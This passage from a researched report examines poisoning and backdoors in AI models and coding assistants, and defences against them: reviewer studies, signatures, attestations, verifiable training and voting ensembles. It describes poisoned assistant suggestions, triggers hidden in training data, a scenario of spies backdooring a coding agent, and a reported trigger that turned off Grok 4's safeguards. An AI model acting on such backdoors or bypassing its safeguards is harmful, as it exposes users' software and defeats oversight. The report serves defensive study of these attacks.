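All ten developers using the generation tool accepted at least one poisoned suggestion, as did seven of the ten using the completion tool. The completion group did better partly because its members usually looked for code on the web first, and the tool made no suggestion when they pasted in a whole example. One developer in that group had already chosen a secure encryption mode but accepted the tool's insecure one while trying to fix an unrelated error.

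In the database task, nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote the same kind of flaw as the generation group, so the poison can't explain that group's high rate. The effect of poisoning is much clearer for the weak encryption mode, which only one developer without a tool used.

The study has no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so its results can't separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of relying on any assistant that sometimes writes insecure code. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable, though the testers hadn't poisoned it. Their significance tests also treat each developer's results as if they came from different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

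Security specialists did no better overall than the other developers. None of the eight specialists who had a tool used a secure encryption key, while two of the 12 other developers with a tool did. Most of the specialists already knew about the general risks, but they said they had concentrated on making the program work in the time available. The results show that expertise doesn't reliably protect people who are in a hurry, although the groups are too small to show that it makes no difference.

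Even when developers wrote secure code, vigilance often had little to do with it. Eight developers without a tool avoided the flaw in the last task because the programming library's default setting was safe. One developer wrote a secure database query by accident while trying to remove errors.

The tasks were artificial, and nobody else reviewed the code. A company might have a second developer read it and a scanner search it for known flaws. The experiment measures how well people protect themselves while they write code, so it doesn't test a company's whole review process.

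#### Asking people to find the flaw

Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, about 90% of them students, and gave them a task closer to reviewing samples for poison. Participants saw two pieces of code and had to point out the vulnerable lines. The flaws were ordinary, and nobody had hidden them. Of the participants, 41.2% found the flaw in managing a security key, 18.5% found the flaw in encryption, and only 8.4% found both.

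If success on the two questions were independent, about 7.6% would have found both. The two skills were almost unrelated in this sample, so a reviewer who is good at finding one kind of flaw may be poor at finding another. If five reviewers each had an 18.5% chance of spotting a flaw and their mistakes were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them spotted it, but they would probably tend to miss the same things.

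Professional reviewers might do much better than students, but reviewing training data would be harder in one respect, because most samples would be clean. In an email follow-up, 91.9% of respondents were also unfamiliar with poisoning attacks on coding assistants.

### Where human review can be relied on

The evidence suggests that people are least likely to notice a flaw when they are concentrating on something else. Developers who accept an assistant's suggestions and data scientists who train on whatever a client sends are both in this position. A company shouldn't rely on their general alertness as a defence against poisoning.

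People can do better when they have a specific question, the relevant evidence and enough time, as Anthropic's auditor did when he searched transcripts that software had already scored for sabotage. By the same logic, a reviewer is more useful for checking a line that a scanner has flagged than for reading thousands of samples to find a suspicious one. The quiz results suggest that the reviewer also needs to be familiar with that kind of flaw.

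People doing threat analysis seem fairly good at suggesting real threats, though they often describe them too vaguely. There is much less evidence that they find all the important ones, so a company still needs checks that work against attacks nobody has listed.

Companies can test their own reviewers instead of relying on these small studies. They can plant known flaws in a test copy of their code or data and count how many the reviewers find during normal work. If the reviewers catch two out of ten, the company needs another control for flaws like the eight they missed.

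## Records, signatures and training methods that limit tampering

Companies can protect a pipeline without looking at the model's answers by recording what goes into each step and who changes it, though each of these controls proves only a narrow claim. A program that compares two files will detect even one changed digit, which is more reliable than asking a tired reviewer to spot a poisoned example.

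### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. A developer who records a dataset's hash can later confirm that a training job read exactly that dataset. For a large corpus, the developer can hash each document and then combine the hashes in pairs until one is left. If the corpus has 260 million documents, someone who has that final hash can confirm that a document belongs to it by using about 28 other hashes, without reading the rest of the corpus.

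ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they share. But an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can probably replace the hash listed beside it. A digital signature addresses this problem because only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature.

In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) present a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that signs models of any format and size. They recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature whenever someone uploads the model, deploys it or uses it to build another.

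Users also need to know whose signature to expect. The tool accepts certificates that people issue to themselves, so whoever copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have given the malicious copy a valid signature of their own.

A valid signature proves that a model's weights are the ones the developer signed, including any backdoor they already had. Suppose a developer unknowingly trains a model on data containing 250 poisoned documents and then signs it. A hospital that downloads the model will find that the signature is valid, even if the poisoning created a backdoor. If somebody removed the backdoor after signing, the check would fail. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance from cybersecurity agencies in eight countries, similarly warns that hashes and signatures don't reveal changes made to data before publication.

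### Records of how a model was made

When a volunteer converts a signed model to GGUF, the developer's signature doesn't cover the new file. A build attestation can connect the new file to the original. It is a signed statement from the system that ran a job, listing the inputs, the program used and the outputs. For the GGUF file, it would give the hash of the original weights and the version of the conversion tool. SLSA, a framework for ordinary software, sets levels of assurance for such statements, and Google (2023) argued for using it with models.

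An attestation issued by a trustworthy, uncompromised system proves that the file came from the listed inputs, but not that those inputs were harmless. Every line of the attestation could be true even if compressing the model activates an attack.

An outsider can sometimes check ordinary software by repeating the build and comparing hashes. NCSC-NZ recommends such reproducible builds for models too, but they are rarely practical for large ones because repeating the training costs about as much as the original run. The resulting weights may also differ without any tampering. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that different types of GPU can produce different weights even when the data, its order and the random seed are the same.

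An inventory, or bill of materials, lists a system's components. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what an inventory for an AI system should contain. For each model, the list includes a hash, the producer and the lineage, such as which earlier model the producer fine-tuned. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, a company with good inventories can quickly work out which of its products descend from that model.

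A signed inventory can still be wrong. The signature shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since, but the author may not be the company that made the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the G7 group itself considers an inventory insufficient without other security tools.

ETSI says developers should record at least the address of each public page they use and when they collected it, because they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If a developer later learns that an attacker bought an expired domain in March, they can use these records to find the pages they collected from that domain after the purchase.

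### Who may change the training data

In May 2025, the NSA and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*, joint guidance on protecting data. It recommends a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not delete them. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and a training job stops if the database fails its certificate check. These measures are meant to prevent any single person or organisation from altering the data without leaving a trace.

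Separation of duties prevents the person who proposes a change from approving it. An attacker then needs two accomplices or two stolen accounts. If each account had a 5% chance of being stolen and the thefts were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.25%. The thefts may not be independent, though, because one phishing campaign could easily fool both people.

These controls are weaker against people whose job is to add data. In the label sabotage case from Grosse's survey, signed revisions would have helped the company identify who was responsible, but only after somebody noticed the bad labels. If an outside contributor poisons a web page, the developer's own crawler adds the page to the ledger as a legitimate entry.

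### Proving which data produced a model

A buyer who outsources training may not want to take the trainer's records on trust. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose ways to check them. The trainer gives an auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint with weights $W$, the auditor calculates

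$$\mathcal{M}(d,W)=\mathbb{E}_{d'}\left[\mathcal{L}(d',W)\right]-\mathcal{L}(d,W),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss and $d'$ is drawn from text held out of training. This measures how much better the model predicts $d$ than text it hasn't seen. The advantage is usually greatest just after the model has trained on $d$, so the auditor can check whether it rises at the point where the trainer claims to have used that example. Testing 1% of the examples costs about 1.3% as much as the original training. The auditor can also repeat suspicious parts of the run.

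In experiments on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, these tests exposed fake histories that joined two separate runs or invented the checkpoints between them. Undeclared data was harder to detect, because an auditor can't test whether a model has memorised text that nobody has disclosed. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to one of the run's 18 segments, the weights moved unusually far during that segment, and repeating it confirmed the discrepancy.

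A few hundred poisoned documents would be a much smaller addition. If they didn't visibly affect how far the weights moved, an auditor who repeated two of the 18 segments at random would have only an 11% chance of picking the segment that contained them, and might not notice the difference even then. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance.

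*Optimistic Verifiable Training* describes a more thorough check, in which the auditor repeats the whole run. If the results differ, the auditor and trainer do a binary search through stored weights to find the first step where they disagree, which takes about 15 comparisons in a run of 18,000 steps. The trainer also supplies information that lets the auditor reproduce the trainer's rounding on different hardware. This check should detect much smaller additions, but the auditor has to pay for a second training run.

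A trainer can produce a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical proof that it did a computation correctly. The auditor can check this proof without a second run and without seeing the private data or the weights. Producing the proof takes a lot of computation, so *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) prove only the training of a small adapter. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proves an evaluation of the finished model, and cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that proves full training.

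| System | What it proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step for an image network | About 15 minutes |
| *VeriLoRA* | One adapter step on one example, for models of 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One adapter step on 2,048 tokens | 17–31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The main operations in an evaluation of a model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

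At 17 seconds a step, proving 10,000 adapter steps would take about 47 hours, which a company might accept for an important model. Proving the same number of steps for *VeriLoRA*'s largest model would take about 29 days. Proving the full pretraining of a large model is still far from practical.

In Liang and colleagues' system, the trainer commits to a set of weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves what score those weights get. This would prevent the kind of cheating in Goyal's experiment, where a developer answered some queries with the response to a different input. But the system still only tests outputs, so it can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the questions. The proof also uses a rounded copy of the weights, which may not behave like the copy that users get.

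#### Checking the random numbers

A proof of training also has to cover the random numbers, or it will miss a backdoor hidden in the starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several servers generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

Choi and colleagues' method includes something close to the second remedy, although they designed it to stop trainers from inventing a false history. The trainer has to use the seed

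$$s=H\left(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\cdots\circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\right),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $d_1,\dots,d_a$ are the training examples, $\circ$ joins strings together and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number of the trainer's choice. The auditor can recompute the starting weights from this seed. A dishonest trainer could try all 4.3 billion values of $s_{\text{rand}}$, but would still be very unlikely to find starting weights with the hidden pattern that Goldwasser's backdoor needs. The trainer could instead make a small change to the weights later, which Choi and colleagues' tests can miss.

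To verify the computation, the buyer must also know what program the trainer should run. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verification is much harder when the buyer is paying for expertise as well as computing power. The town council in the earlier example hired a firm partly to choose the data and the training method, so it had no agreed program to check.

All these proofs are meant to catch a trainer who lies. An honest developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned web pages would pass them.

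### Training many models and taking a vote

Certified defences limit the effect of poison without requiring anybody to find it. One version, for classifiers, works like this:

1. Use a hash of each training example to assign it to one of $k$ portions.
2. Train a separate model on each portion, with fixed random seeds.
3. Give each new input to all $k$ models and return the most common answer.

An added example affects only one portion, so it can change at most one model's vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up cuts the winner's lead by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, then $r$ poisoned examples can't change the answer as long as

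$$r<\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}.$$

For example, if 700 of 1,000 models call an email spam and 300 call it safe, spam leads by 400 votes. Adding 199 examples could not have changed the result, regardless of their content or any trigger in the email. An attacker who added 200 might force a tie. Replacing an existing example counts as two changes because it can affect two portions.

To tolerate 250 poisoned documents in a language model's pretraining data, a developer would need a lead of at least 501 votes, and so at least 501 models even if they all agree. Dividing the 260 billion tokens from Souly's largest experiment among 501 models would give each about 519 million. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with 26 million weights, about one five-hundredth the size of Souly's largest. A vote among such small models would be a poor substitute for the large one. Training each model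 at full size, without undertraining it, would take about 500 times as much text.

The guarantee is conservative because it assumes that a single document can take over a model. Souly and colleagues needed more than 100 documents to poison the models they tested. If the threshold of about 250 also held for models this small, which they didn't test, an attacker would need about 63,000 documents to control a majority of the 501 models. Splitting the data might therefore protect against many more poisoned documents than the guarantee covers.

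Voting is also harder with free text, because two models can give the same answer in different words and split the vote. The models could vote on each token instead, but then the guarantee has to hold for every token in the answer, and the winning token's lead will be small wherever several words would do equally well. Splitting only the fine-tuning data isn't enough, because if all the models start from one pretrained model, a backdoor in it could control every vote.

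The method is more practical for narrow tasks, such as sorting support tickets. A developer can also keep all of a website's pages in the same portion, so that the guarantee is measured in poisoned sites instead of poisoned pages. The supplement maker could then change only one vote by putting all four hundred posts on one forum. NSA suggests similar checks for data crawled from the web, such as trusting an image's caption only if the same image and caption appear together on many sites. It also recommends combining the answers of several different models, but this may not help if their training data all contained the same poison.

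### Official advice and what companies do

Some official advice fits the experimental evidence badly. NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, which made little difference in Souly's experiments. NSA also says that sudden changes in a model's performance are more likely to indicate an attack, while gradual ones are more likely to indicate a natural change in the data, but a backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger may cause neither kind of change.

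Web-crawled data has no trusted original to hash, so NSA recommends that organisations avoid it if they lack the resources to check it. But developers of general-purpose language models can hardly do without it.

NCSC-NZ states that the 2025 joint guidance on data security confirmed that attackers are already poisoning training data. The guidance describes the methods and calls them viable threats, but it doesn't describe a real case.

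Much of the advice is also voluntary. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says its list creates no requirements. ETSI's standard uses mandatory language, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it, but a standard generally binds a company only if a law or contract refers to it.

Evidence that organisations have adopted model signing is limited. OpenSSF says contributors from Google, Meta, Microsoft and other large companies helped develop its signing tool, but that doesn't show that those companies sign all their models. HiddenLayer, which helps lead the project, reports that NVIDIA is adopting the standard for its model catalogue. In April 2025, Maruseac and colleagues described signatures for datasets as future work. Signatures protect users only if somebody checks them, and Nguyen's study of public code found no files that checked where a model came from.

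### Integrity as well as secrecy

Banerjee, who works on AI policy at the think tank IAPS, argues that companies training expensive models need to protect the models' integrity as well as prevent theft of their weights. Protecting integrity means ensuring that nobody secretly changes a model, its data or the systems that run it. RAND has published a detailed framework for keeping weights secret, but Banerjee says there is no equivalent for integrity. The case for protecting integrity is especially clear for open-weight models, which have no secret weights to steal but can still be poisoned or replaced.

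Banerjee imagines spies poisoning a coding agent that writes most of the new software at large American companies. One successful attack could put security holes in thousands of products. He doubts this exact plan would work, because a backdoor that reacted to every American codebase would probably show up in testing. An obscure trigger would be harder to find but would affect fewer systems, unless the spies could also insert the trigger into code they had already broken into.

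Banerjee's closest real example is Grok 4. According to him, its training data contained so many posts by one security researcher about defeating safeguards that a short prompt associated with that researcher turned off the model's safeguards. Nobody is known to have intended this. Banerjee doesn't describe a test that rules out the model finding the posts through a live search. If his explanation is right, public text can create a working trigger in a commercial model without anyone planning it.

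Banerjee proposes a check for developers who can prove that nobody has altered their stored training data. The developer runs the whole dataset through the finished model and watches for misbehaviour, which could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. Choi and colleagues assume that running a model on text takes a third as much computation as training on it, so even reading the data once would take a lot of computation, and generating answers would take more. The check could also miss a backdoor like Hu's, because the poisoned documents only describe the trigger, while the agent responds to it during a user's task.
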